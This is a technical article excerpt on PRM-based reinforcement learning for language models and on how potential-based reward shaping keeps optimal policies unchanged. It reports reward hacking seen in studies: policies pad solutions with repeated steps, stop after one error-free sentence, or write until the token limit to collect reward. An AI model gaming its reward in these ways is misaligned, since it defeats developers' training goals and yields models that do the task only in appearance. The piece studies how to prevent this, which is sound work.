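| Success reward + normalised process scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success reward + normalised process scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |

After one pass through the training questions, summed process scores had cut the model's greedy accuracy to less than half its level before training. Gao and colleagues report this early figure because the model got worse later. An ORM also predicts success, but here it contributed only one score per solution. The ORM row shows that adding this score neither helped nor hurt. It presumably didn't help because the success reward already gave the true outcome.

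### Normalised scores

The normalised variant in the table copies a rule from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a language model for mathematics. The rule works as follows:

1. Sample a group of solutions to the same question and score every step in all of them.
2. Subtract the group's average score from each step score and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Weight each token by the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution.

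Suppose the group consists of the three pen solutions. Their 27 scores average 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The normalised scores add up to 2.2 for solution A, 7.7 for B and −9.9 for C. A rambling step scored at 0.6 now lowers the total, because 0.6 is below the average. But a restatement scored at 0.9 is above the average and still adds about 0.9, so the padded solution still has a much higher total than the concise one.

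This may partly explain why the normalised run seemed to train well in epoch 2 and then collapsed. Gao and colleagues call the rule unstable and show accuracy dropping from the third epoch, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause.

In DeepSeek's own experiments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on two benchmarks with normalised step scores than with a single score per solution. But that single score also came from a learned reward model, so the comparison doesn't show that step scores are better than checking the answer. DeepSeek also limited solutions to 1,024 tokens when training its main 7-billion-parameter model, which leaves much less room for padding. In a variant with repeated rounds, it kept training the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, so the scores could adapt as the policy changed. Any of these differences could explain why DeepSeek saw a gain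 when Gao's team saw a collapse.

### Adding repeated steps by hand

Many factors affect a training run at once, so Gao and colleagues also tested the reward on its own. They lengthened correct solutions by hand, either adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence. They then compared each solution's return before and after the change.

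With summed process scores, adding nonsense or repeating a middle step raised the return far above that of the original solution. Subtracting a penalty for each step didn't prevent this. Dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the final sentence was repeated, because enough repetitions earned more than the original solution. The penalty failed in that case too.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM fails to identify meaningless repetition as poor. This criticism is partly misplaced, because repeating a correct line leaves the chance of success about where it was, so a PRM with perfect forecasts would give nearly the same result in this test. The fix is to stop using the score as a reward for the line.

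### Would any bonus for each step cause padding?

A simpler explanation doesn't involve forecasts. If every step earns a positive score and the language model decides how many steps to write, it can raise its total reward by writing more of them. A flat bonus of 0.1 per line would have this effect, and so would a score for correctness, since a step that only repeats something true is still correct. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw training collapse when they summed the scores of a PRM trained on human correctness labels.

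Two studies of agents, language models that use software tools over many turns, also fit this explanation. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model edits videos, and a judge rewards desirable behaviour in each turn, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting. When this process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model continued to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. The paper suggests that the model may have overused the rewarded behaviours and used up its allowed turns. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem.

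The other study, *T1* (2026), trains agents that work in a computer terminal and rewards them for the number of tests their work passes. Passing a test is real progress, unlike a restatement. But the paper warns that this reward can encourage agents to prolong their work just to pass more tests, so that the number of turns grows uncontrollably. The danger seems manageable there, because the default run of the paper's 122-billion-parameter model used this reward without adjusting for length.

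The simpler explanation is right about why length increases, but the remedy it implies, making the average step worth zero or less, doesn't work when the scores are forecasts. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.7 from every process score in the pen example. The first line of solution A raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 but gets a reward of −0.1. A restatement after the third line leaves the chance at 0.9 and gets 0.2. The subtraction penalizes the useful line and rewards the useless one because each score mostly reflects the prefix that the step started from. No constant can correct this, since the right amount to subtract differs at each prefix.

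### Does the PRM fail to recognise junk?

Another explanation is that the PRM is at fault, and that adding up the scores would be safe with a better one. There is good evidence that PRMs reward junk, including when their scores aren't added up.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, with PRM scores as the only reward. They used two PRMs and did not add up the step scores from either. With a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the reward was the last step's score. With a Qwen PRM, which looks for the first error, it was the lowest step score in the solution.

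With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the team had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On a separate set of problems, training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no error, so its lowest score is high.

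These problems were probably too hard for such a small model, and with so few correct solutions to reinforce, low accuracy alone proves little. The difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the one-sentence answers as easily. When the team removed the question and left only the solution, the Qwen PRM's score also fell by only 0.07 on average. A score that depends so little on the question can't reliably measure whether the solution answers it.

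*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports another failure that did not involve padding, in Qwen2.5-7B trained on PRM rewards alone. With a standard supervised PRM, the policy collapsed around iteration 30 and began to produce empty or extremely short responses. With another PRM, it put its whole solution into a single long step.

A mistaken PRM can thus ruin training even when its scores are not summed. Summing the scores of a PRM with perfect forecasts also causes a problem, because it rewards extra steps, as the calculation of E[K · R] shows. The two faults should be distinguishable from the solutions they produce. Summing perfect forecasts should lead to long, mostly correct solutions, since padding a correct solution adds more reward than padding a wrong one. A mistaken PRM whose scores are not summed should lead to wrong solutions with high scores and no particular tendency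 towards length.

Gao and colleagues saw solutions that were long and wrong, which suggests that both faults were present. By the end of the first epoch their model was right about one time in nine, so calibrated scores on its prefixes would have averaged far less than the 0.98 and 0.97 in the example. The PRM's scores did drop below 0.2 later in that solution, but this made little difference to the incentive to add steps, because eight steps like "nothing", at 0.13 each, earn more than the best single step can. The sum would be safe only if the PRM gave exactly zero to every useless step, and zero would be a wrong forecast whenever the right answer was still within reach.

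### Step scores that can be added

Adding is legitimate when the scores concern different events, as they do for some correctness labels. Let q_k be a score of the kind Lightman and colleagues multiply to rank solutions, the probability that step k is correct if all earlier steps are. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum:

log q_1 + log q_2 + … + log q_K = log(q_1 · q_2 · … · q_K)

No probability exceeds 1, so no term in this sum is positive, and an extra step cannot raise the total. If every step is correct with probability 0.99, four steps add up to −0.04 and ten steps to −0.10. A restatement that cannot be wrong has q = 1 and adds zero.

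A developer who uses this sum as a reward still needs the success reward as well, because the highest possible total is zero and a language model can reach it by writing nothing. Putting ten claims on one line shouldn't change the true total, since the probability that all ten are correct is the same, but a real PRM may give one long line a higher score than the total for ten short ones. The sum is also very sensitive to low scores. A single step at q = 0.001 contributes −6.9, as much as almost 700 steps at q = 0.99.

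The same formula doesn't justify adding the logarithms of forecasts. Suppose the chance of success on a hard problem stays at 0.1 for several lines, until a line with the key idea raises it to 1. Each early line lowers the sum by 2.3, even if it contains no mistake. This rule therefore discourages trying anything difficult as well as padding.

Developers can also reward the reasoning without adding anything up across steps. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train language models to compare two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. A wrong choice earns 0. A right choice earns 1, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if the critique is similar enough to one written by a person. Because the bonus is given at most once, a model can't collect more of it by writing a longer critique. In tests on two models, this reward worked better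 than rewarding the right choice alone, with a steady advantage after about 70 training steps. The task differs from solving mathematics problems, but the result suggests that judging the reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

### What DeepSeek reported about PRMs

DeepSeek later had less success with PRMs. It tried them early in the development of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but gave them up. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek struggled to define a single step outside narrow kinds of task and to check intermediate steps. It also found that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a retraining pipeline. These objections concern the PRM and its labels rather than the rule for combining the scores.

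*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the same problem with a reward model that didn't score steps. During training with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declined. This supports DeepSeek's general distrust of learned rewards, and it also means the failure with PRMs may not have come from scoring individual steps.

Later experiments support much of the warning. The policies trained by Tiwari and colleagues and in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* all learned to earn high scores without solving the problems. But in each of these runs the PRM was the only source of reward. "Inevitably" is too strong for training that keeps the success reward and changes how the process scores enter the total. Gao and colleagues tried two such changes, capping the scores and using the difference between neighbouring scores, and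 with either one the same small model trained stably for all five epochs.

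## Using differences of scores: potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to teach an agent first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They describe the second task as harder than it looks, because the agent has to balance and steer towards a place at the same time. To help it, they added a reward for riding towards the goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they hadn't punished the agent for riding away from the goal, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away.

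Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle with four positions leading to a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If we add a bonus of 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because going forward and back then gives a total of −2, as it did before the bonus.

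We get the same effect if we number the four positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and make the reward for each move equal to the change in number. These numbers are called a potential. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, work out the analogy with physics that the name suggests. The net height a walker gains depends only on where the walk starts and ends, so a walker who returns to the starting point gains none.

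### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. Take any Markov decision process with a reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and choose any function Φ that gives each state a number. Then change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and leave everything else as it was. The theorem is that a policy is optimal in the new process if and only if it is optimal in the old one. When γ = 1, the proof also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, where Φ = 0. A limit on the length of a solution makes sure that a language model reaches one.

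One proof uses the optimal action value Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the states that may follow. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

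Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The subtracted Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every a′. The first three terms in the brackets are now the shaped reward r′, so this is the Bellman equation of the new process, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The equation has only one solution, and therefore

Q′*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

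At any given state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any fixed policy π, not only the optimal one. If the potential after line 2 of the pen solution is 0.8, and three possible next lines have action values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their values after shaping are 0.1, 0 and −0.3.

This wider version matters for language models because they rarely become optimal. If one policy solves 70% of problems and another solves 60%, the first is still 0.1 ahead after shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) also states that shaping keeps the whole ordering of policies.

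The other proof adds up the shaping rewards along a finite trace. Discounting multiplies the reward for step k by γ^{k−1}, which gives

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1)] + … + [γ^K Φ(s_K) − γ^{K−1} Φ(s_{K−1})] = γ^K Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the finished trace has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s_0) remains. Since s_0 is just the question, the language model can't influence Φ(s_0), and shaping shifts the return of every solution by the same amount. Jenner and colleagues give the same argument for endless traces, where the last term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

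Developers can also use the cancelling sum to check their training code. They can log the shaping rewards for several solutions to one question and compute the discounted total for each solution. If the totals differ, the code contains a mistake or breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

### Rewards of any other form

Ng and colleagues also showed that a shaping reward must be a difference of potentials to be safe in general. For any shaping reward of another form, there is at least one decision process in which adding it changes the optimal policies, though the same reward may be harmless in many other processes.

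For example, suppose a developer adds 0.1 to the reward for a correct final answer. This bonus isn't a difference of potentials. From the same unfinished solution, a right last line earns the extra 0.1 and a wrong one doesn't, whereas shaping with a potential that is zero at the end would add the same amount to both. The bonus is still harmless here because it only raises the reward for success from 1 to 1.1. It would do harm in a task where the true reward was 0.05 higher for some other last line than for the correct one, because it would reverse their order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

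The original proof assumes nothing about which states can follow which, so an agent might jump from any state to any other. Language models can't do this, because a new line always extends the current prefix. Jenner and colleagues show that the result still holds when something is known about the possible transitions, provided the agent can have a separate action for each state it might reach next. Text generation meets this condition, since every possible next line leads to its own prefix. A shaping reward for text that is safe for every possible success reward must therefore have the same discounted total on every trace from a given question. Summed process scores don't meet this requirement, since the three pen solutions have different totals.

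In text generation, however, writing a reward as a difference of potentials isn't enough to secure the guarantee. A prefix contains its whole past, so with γ = 1 a developer can define Φ(s_k) as the sum of all process scores up to step k. The difference between neighbouring potentials is then p_k, the same reward that caused the padding. Only the requirement that the final potential be zero excludes this reward, because the last step would have to cancel the sum of all the earlier scores. Jenner and colleagues make a related point in an appendix. If only one path connects any two states, every reward passes a test that compares paths with the same start and end, so passing it is uninformative.

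*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning as the potential and claims that the optimal policies don't change. But the differences in this score add up to the score of the finished response, which varies from one response to another, so the guarantee doesn't hold.

Shaping without a guarantee can still work well. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds, with no restriction on their form. In a task where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% when the language model could revise its reward function after short training runs. In a task where the agent has to avoid lava, a reward function written in one attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. Results varied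 widely between runs, and the drop may reflect slower learning as much as a change in the optimal policy. A developer who uses such a reward has to test whether it helps or hurts.

### Process scores as the potential

To apply the theorem, a developer sets Φ(s_k) = p_k for every unfinished prefix, Φ = 0 for the finished trace, and γ = 1. The reward for each step before the last is then

p_k − p_{k−1}

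and the reward for the last step is

R − p_{K−1}

The score of the finished solution, p_K, no longer matters, because the success reward takes its place. If the PRM gave solution C's wrong answer a score of 1.0, no reward would change.

| Solution | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, four-line answer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B, the same with padding | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, then 0 six times, then 0.1 | 0.5 |
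| C, long and wrong | 0.1, then 0 eleven times, then −0.6 | −0.5 |

Each total equals R − p_0, which is R − 0.5 for this question. Solution C beat solution A under summed scores at α = 1, but it now trails A by 1, as it would with the success reward alone.

If the PRM's scores are exact values for the policy in training, each of these step rewards is the step's advantage. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes how this would work with ideal scores in formal mathematics, where software checks every step of a proof. The reward would be positive along the valid part of the proof, negative at the first error, and zero after that. The paper treats this pattern as a model for good step rewards, since nobody has the exact values.

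Padding earns nothing in solution B only because the PRM scores the prefix at 0.9 both before and after the restatement. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, observes that no cycle of states brings a net benefit under potential-based shaping. This explains why the bicycle gains nothing by circling, since it returns to a place with the same potential. It doesn't explain why padding earns nothing, because every line makes the prefix longer, so a language model never returns to an old state.

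A less accurate PRM might raise its score from 0.9 to 0.95 after a restatement. The restatement would then earn 0.05, but the last line would earn 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the total would still be 0.5. So padding can't raise the total for the whole solution, even when the PRM scores it as progress. With shaping and a zero potential at the end, the rambling solution that earned 146.42 in Gao and colleagues' experiment could have earned at most 5, the reward for a correct answer.

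Solutions A and B now have equal totals because the success reward doesn't distinguish between them, and shaping preserves this tie. Developers who want shorter solutions have to change the objective. *Length Value Model* (2026) draws this distinction for a model that predicts the length of an answer. A length penalty changes the language model's objective, while using the predicted length as a potential only redistributes information over the individual tokens. *SHAPE* (2026) starts from a potential that tracks progress through a solution and adds a length-dependent discount factor to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress.

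Useful steps can also earn nothing. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) measures average accuracy after each step and rewards the change. Accuracy often stayed the same over many steps, because a solution may need several of them together before its chances improve, so most rewards were zero, which hindered training. The paper therefore looks a limited number of steps ahead and gives earlier steps a reduced share of the next large change. This makes feedback more frequent, but a step that only restates earlier work can now earn a share if it comes just before a decisive one. The rewards also no longer cancel as they do in the theorem, because the same improvement counts more than once.

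### When the potential is wrong

Neither proof assumes that the potential is accurate. Suppose the PRM wrongly scores the correct third line of solution A at 0.2 instead of 0.9. The reward is then −0.6 for that line and 0.8 for the last line, so the total is still 0.5.

The size of the potential doesn't affect the ranking either. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 20, the four lines of solution A get 2, 4, 2 and −17, a total of −9. Solution C gets 2 for its first line, nothing for the next eleven and −12 for the last, a total of −10, which is still 1 less than solution A's.

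For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't depend on how developers made the training labels. Whether a model is trained on soft Monte Carlo labels, hard ones or human judgements of correctness, its score is a function of the prefix, and any such function can serve as a potential. The labels affect only how helpful the step rewards are. Hard-label scores flatten out near 1, so a step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 gets almost no reward.

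Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, tested four potentials in a decision process with three states. An agent can move forward twice to earn a reward of 1, or stay at the start and receive a penalty of 0.1 each time. One potential was deliberately misleading, with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. Moving forward was optimal with all four.

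This result supports the theorem less than it appears to. When the potential was 1 everywhere, the best shaped return was 0.71. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where 0.81 is the final state's potential discounted over two steps. The final state therefore kept its potential of 1. The theorem allows scores at unfinished states to be arbitrarily wrong, but it requires the final state's potential to be zero if the process stops there. If the final state's potential had been −20, staying at the start forever would have had a higher shaped return than finishing.

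A bad potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find. Müller and Kudenko train a potential for simulated robots using a small vision language model, which compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. A small model makes more mistakes than a large one, but they argue that with potential-based shaping these mistakes only reduce the gain in learning speed. Using the same scores directly as rewards could lead to a worse policy, they argue.

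They also keep the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the step into the goal always gets a positive reward. In the pen example with scores multiplied by 20, by contrast, writing the correct answer gets a reward of −17. The solution's total reward is still right relative to the other solutions, but an algorithm that hasn't yet learned to connect the last step with the earlier ones may at first learn to avoid that step.

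### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora explains more precisely how a potential can help or hinder learning, using the example of Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimated action values for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the best estimate at the next state.

Suppose two learners have the same experiences. The first starts with a table Q and receives shaping rewards. The second gets no shaping rewards, but its table starts at Q(s, a) + Φ(s). After a step from s to s′, the first learner's error, the amount by which its estimate was off, is

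r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's error is

r + γ max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The potentials don't depend on the action, so we can move them outside the maximum, which shows that the two errors are equal. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, and the tables still differ by exactly Φ after the update. By induction, they differ by Φ throughout training.

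The first learner's estimates all start at 0, so its error on the third line of solution A is the shaping reward, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The second learner starts with estimates of 0.8 before the line and 0.9 after it, so its error is also 0.1.

The two learners also choose actions in the same way, because the usual selection rules depend only on differences between the action values at the current state, and adding Φ(s) to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. In Q-learning, a potential therefore serves as an initial estimate of the values, which the learner corrects with experience. PRM scores that predict success are well suited to this role.

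Poor initial estimates can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora discusses tasks in which an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the initial estimates are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If they are too high and actions have predictable results, the agent needs only polynomial time, because it keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered.

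The ideal potential in the classical theory is the optimal value function V*. Shaping with it makes the optimal value of every state zero, so a learner can find the best action by looking one step ahead. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time. They approximated V* as −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

This advice needs adjusting for written reasoning. A perfect solver with room to keep writing could recover from the line "a quarter of £12 is £4", or from almost any other slip. V* would then be 1 at nearly every unfinished prefix, and its differences would give no guidance until the last line. Forecasts for a solver that sometimes fails to recover are more informative about individual steps.

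Wiewiora's result also doesn't apply directly to language models, which have far too many possible prefixes for a table and usually learn by policy gradients. How shaping affects those gradients is a separate question from which policies are optimal. Even in robotics, the practical gains can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot, although the results depended less on how the researchers scaled the rewards.

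### Limits of the guarantee

Policy invariance concerns which policies are best, but a training run may stop long before it reaches one of them. Runs with and without shaping can therefore end with quite different language models, even though the same policies are optimal in both. Developers add shaping in the hope that this difference will be an improvement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Hounwanou and colleagues prove a result only about which policies are best, and leave open whether their method learns faster in practice.

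The theorem also concerns the sum of rewards, but many training algorithms process rewards further before using them. *TACO* (2026) trains language models to use tools, and rewards the change in the correctness of the model's answer from before to after using a tool. Its appendix proves policy invariance, but the method also normalises rewards across a group of solutions. The paper therefore presents the proof as an argument for the form of the reward and does not claim invariance for the whole training procedure.

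Another limit is that shaping preserves the faults of the success reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares process and outcome rewards in small language models, notes that rewarding only the final answer encourages correct answers regardless of the reasoning, and often leaves the reasoning brittle or inconsistent. Suppose a language model answers the pen question in two lines: "18 pens at half a pound each; the order costs £9". The price per pen is wrong and the discount is missing, but the answer is right, so R = 1.

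A PRM trained on human labels might correctly give the flawed first line a low score, such as 0.05. With shaping, that line earns −0.45. The last line then earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and the total is 0.5, the same as for solution A. The correct low score cancels out in the same way as the PRM's mistaken scores for padding. Shaping therefore can't make a sound solution worth more than a flawed one with the same answer. To do that, a developer has to change the success reward itself, for instance by withholding it when a separate check finds an error in the reasoning.

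## Keeping the guarantee in language-model training

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, however bad the scores at unfinished prefixes are, provided that the shaping rewards cancel. Ordinary training code can easily prevent this by cutting off a response at the token limit, clipping negative rewards, or rescaling all rewards before using them. Each of these can leave some shaping reward in the total, which the language model can learn to collect.

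With a dense weight α and γ = 1, the shaped rewards are α(p_k − p_{k−1}) for each step before the last and R − αp_{K−1} for the last step, so they add up to R − αp_0. The guarantee still holds with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because subtracting the same αp_0 from the total reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the tradeoff between reward and penalty.

### Zero potential at the end

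Müller and Kudenko cite Grześ (2017) for the requirement that, in tasks of finite length, every terminal state have a potential of zero. They therefore define the potential as zero at terminal states and as a scaled score everywhere else.

The easy mistake is to keep the PRM's score for the finished solution. The code then looks simpler, because every step gets α(p_k − p_{k−1}) and the success reward comes on top. But the total is now

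R + α(p_K − p_0)

and the language model can influence p_K. Suppose that p_0 = 0.5 and α = 3. A wrong answer that the PRM scores at 0.9 earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, while a right answer scored at 0.5 earns only 1.0. With a potential of zero at the end, the totals are −1.5 and −0.5, and the right answer is ahead by 1 again.

A wrong answer gets more reward than a right one when its final PRM score is higher by more than 1/α. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this can't happen when α is 1 or less, but a less accurate policy can still get a higher average reward than a more accurate one. Suppose α = 0.5, and ignore p_0, which is the same for both policies. A policy that is right 70% of the time, with an average final score of 0.5, gets 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95. One that is right 60% of the time, with an average final score of 0.9, gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05. Training would favour the second policy even though it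 is less accurate.

The leftover term αp_K works like an outcome reward model's score added at the end. Gao and colleagues found that adding such a score made almost no difference in their runs, so a small leftover term won't necessarily ruin training.

### Responses cut off at the token limit

A response that reaches the token limit usually stops without an answer, so R = 0. The developer still has to decide what value the potential takes at the cutoff.

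If the code leaves the last score p in place, a response that stops without an answer earns α(p − p_0). With room to finish, the language model would earn V − αp_0 on average, where V is its true chance of success. It therefore earns more by not answering whenever αp is greater than V. A model that rambles like solution C, with a score of 0.6 and no real chance of success, earns 0.1 at α = 1 by writing until the limit and −0.5 by giving its wrong answer. At α = 3, this can happen even with exact scores. From a prefix with a 0.9 chance of success, the model earns 1.2 by never answering and −0.6 on average by answering. The same happens if the model ends its response early, at a high score, without giving an answer.

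The safe choice is to treat a cutoff at the token limit as a normal ending, with R = 0 and a potential of zero. The total is then −αp_0, the same as for a wrong answer. This fits the theorem because the prefix determines how many tokens the model has used, so the state includes how close the model is to the limit. This choice penalises a promising solution that was cut off, but so does the success reward alone.

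Some developers may prefer to drop cut-off responses from training. A dropped response has no weight, while a wrong answer usually has a negative one. Training therefore pushes the model away from wrong answers but not away from writing until it is cut off, which is a poor incentive on questions the model usually gets wrong.

A checker that runs out of time raises the same problem. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the proof-checking software Lean has 15 seconds to check each proof. A proof that takes longer counts as a failure and gets zero reward for its outcome and for each of its steps. If Lean finishes and rejects the proof, each step before the first error gets −0.05 and each later one gets −0.1. A proof that is too slow to check therefore gets a slightly higher reward than one that Lean rejects in time.

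### One discount factor

The discount in the shaping term must be the same as the one in the return. Most language-model training uses γ = 1 for the return, but a developer may copy the shaping formula from a robotics project with γ = 0.99. Call the discount in the shaping term γ_s. The shaping rewards then add up to

−αp_0 − α(1 − γ_s)(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_{K−1})

Each unfinished prefix now reduces the total reward in proportion to its score. Consider two solutions with 150 unfinished prefixes each, at γ_s = 0.99 and α = 1. If every prefix of the correct solution scores 0.9, that solution loses 0.01 × 150 × 0.9 = 1.35. If every prefix of the incorrect solution scores 0.1, it loses only 0.15. After adding R, the incorrect solution is ahead by 0.2, even though the PRM scored both accurately. A response of this length is short if each token counts as a step.

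The opposite mismatch, with a discounted return and γ_s = 1, leaves a positive remainder:

α(1 − γ)(p_1 + γp_2 + … + γ^{K−2}p_{K−1})

This is a small, discounted version of the summed process scores, so it rewards the model for staying at a high score. *SHAPE*, by contrast, deliberately changes the objective through its discount.

*Length Value Model* lists a shared discount among its conditions. Its potential also contains a second discount. With l tokens left to write, the model's target is −(1 − γ^l), which keeps the predictions between −1 and 0 even for very long responses. This second discount can have any value, since only the discount that multiplies Φ(s′) in the shaping term has to match the one used in the return. The target is also zero when no tokens are left, whereas a developer has to replace a PRM's final score with zero.

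### Losses as well as gains

If training rewards gains in the score but ignores losses, to avoid punishing exploration, the language model can collect reward by repeatedly lowering and raising the score. Suppose a solution scores 0.9. The model writes a line that casts doubt on its result, which lowers the score to 0.5, then withdraws the doubt, which returns it to 0.9. If both changes count, the model earns −0.4 and then 0.4, which cancel. If only gains count, it earns 0.4 each time, and after three rounds it has earned 1.2, more than the success reward. The cycling agent rode in circles because its reward had the same flaw.

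Capping every loss at 0.1 has a similar effect, because each round still earns 0.3. The same problem arises if the code squares the differences or weights gains and losses differently.

A developer worried about extreme rewards can clip or compress the scores before taking differences, because the transformed scores still depend only on the prefix and so remain a valid potential. Müller and Kudenko pass their model's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The differences between the mapped scores keep their signs and still cancel.

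### A scorer that changes during training

Developers may want to update the PRM while the language model trains, because scores that predict success go out of date as the model improves. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree on whether the shaping guarantee still holds in that case. Müller and Kudenko state that policy invariance is preserved when the potential changes over time, citing Devlin and Kudenko (2012). According to *Length Value Model*, the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential changes together with the policy.

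Both statements are correct, but they concern different theorems. The 1999 theorem assumes a single fixed function Φ(s). Devlin and Kudenko extended it to a potential that also depends on time, with the shaping reward

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the trace reached s, and t′ is the time it reached s′. The code must record the potential when the trace reaches a prefix and subtract that same number when the trace moves on, so that the sum cancels as before.

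Suppose the old PRM scores the pen solution 0.6 after line 1 and 0.8 after line 2, and an update then lowers the score after line 2 to 0.6. The new PRM gives 0.9 after line 3. If the code subtracts the recorded 0.8, the reward for line 3 is 0.1. If it rescores the first two lines with the new PRM and subtracts 0.6, the reward is 0.3, which adds an extra 0.2 to the solution's total reward.

Hounwanou and colleagues make a similar mistake with a fixed PRM-like score. Their potential depends on the agent's state and current subgoal. At each step, their algorithm scores both the old and new states for the old subgoal, and switches to the next subgoal only afterwards. Suppose an agent picks up a key, and the resulting state scores 1.0 for "find the key" but only 0.2 for "open the door". The agent has received credit up to 1.0, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so the agent keeps 0.8 (before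 discounting). Their proof assumes that the scores cancel, which would require scoring the new state for the new subgoal. Their method also replans at regular intervals and after failures, so the agent can keep leftover credit many times.

Scoring every prefix of a response with the same version of the PRM is easier with language models, because they usually write the whole response before the PRM scores it. The same version should also score all the responses that the training algorithm compares with each other. If one version gives the question a p_0 of 0.5 and another gives it 0.6, two equally good responses have totals that differ by 0.1α.

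Müller and Kudenko's robots learn from a store of past experience. After each update of the potential, the algorithm recomputes all the shaping rewards in the store, so the learner never mixes rewards from two versions of the potential. A learned value network still has to adjust after each update, because under shaping it estimates V − αΦ instead of V, and a change in Φ makes its old estimates wrong by α times that change.

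*Length Value Model* therefore recommends training the potential first and then freezing it. The recommendation rests on theory, since the paper includes no reinforcement learning experiments. The 2012 result shows that updating the potential needn't change which policies are best, but a frozen PRM still gives the learner a steadier target. However, its scores become outdated as the language model changes during training, so developers have to weigh stability against accuracy.

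### Group normalisation

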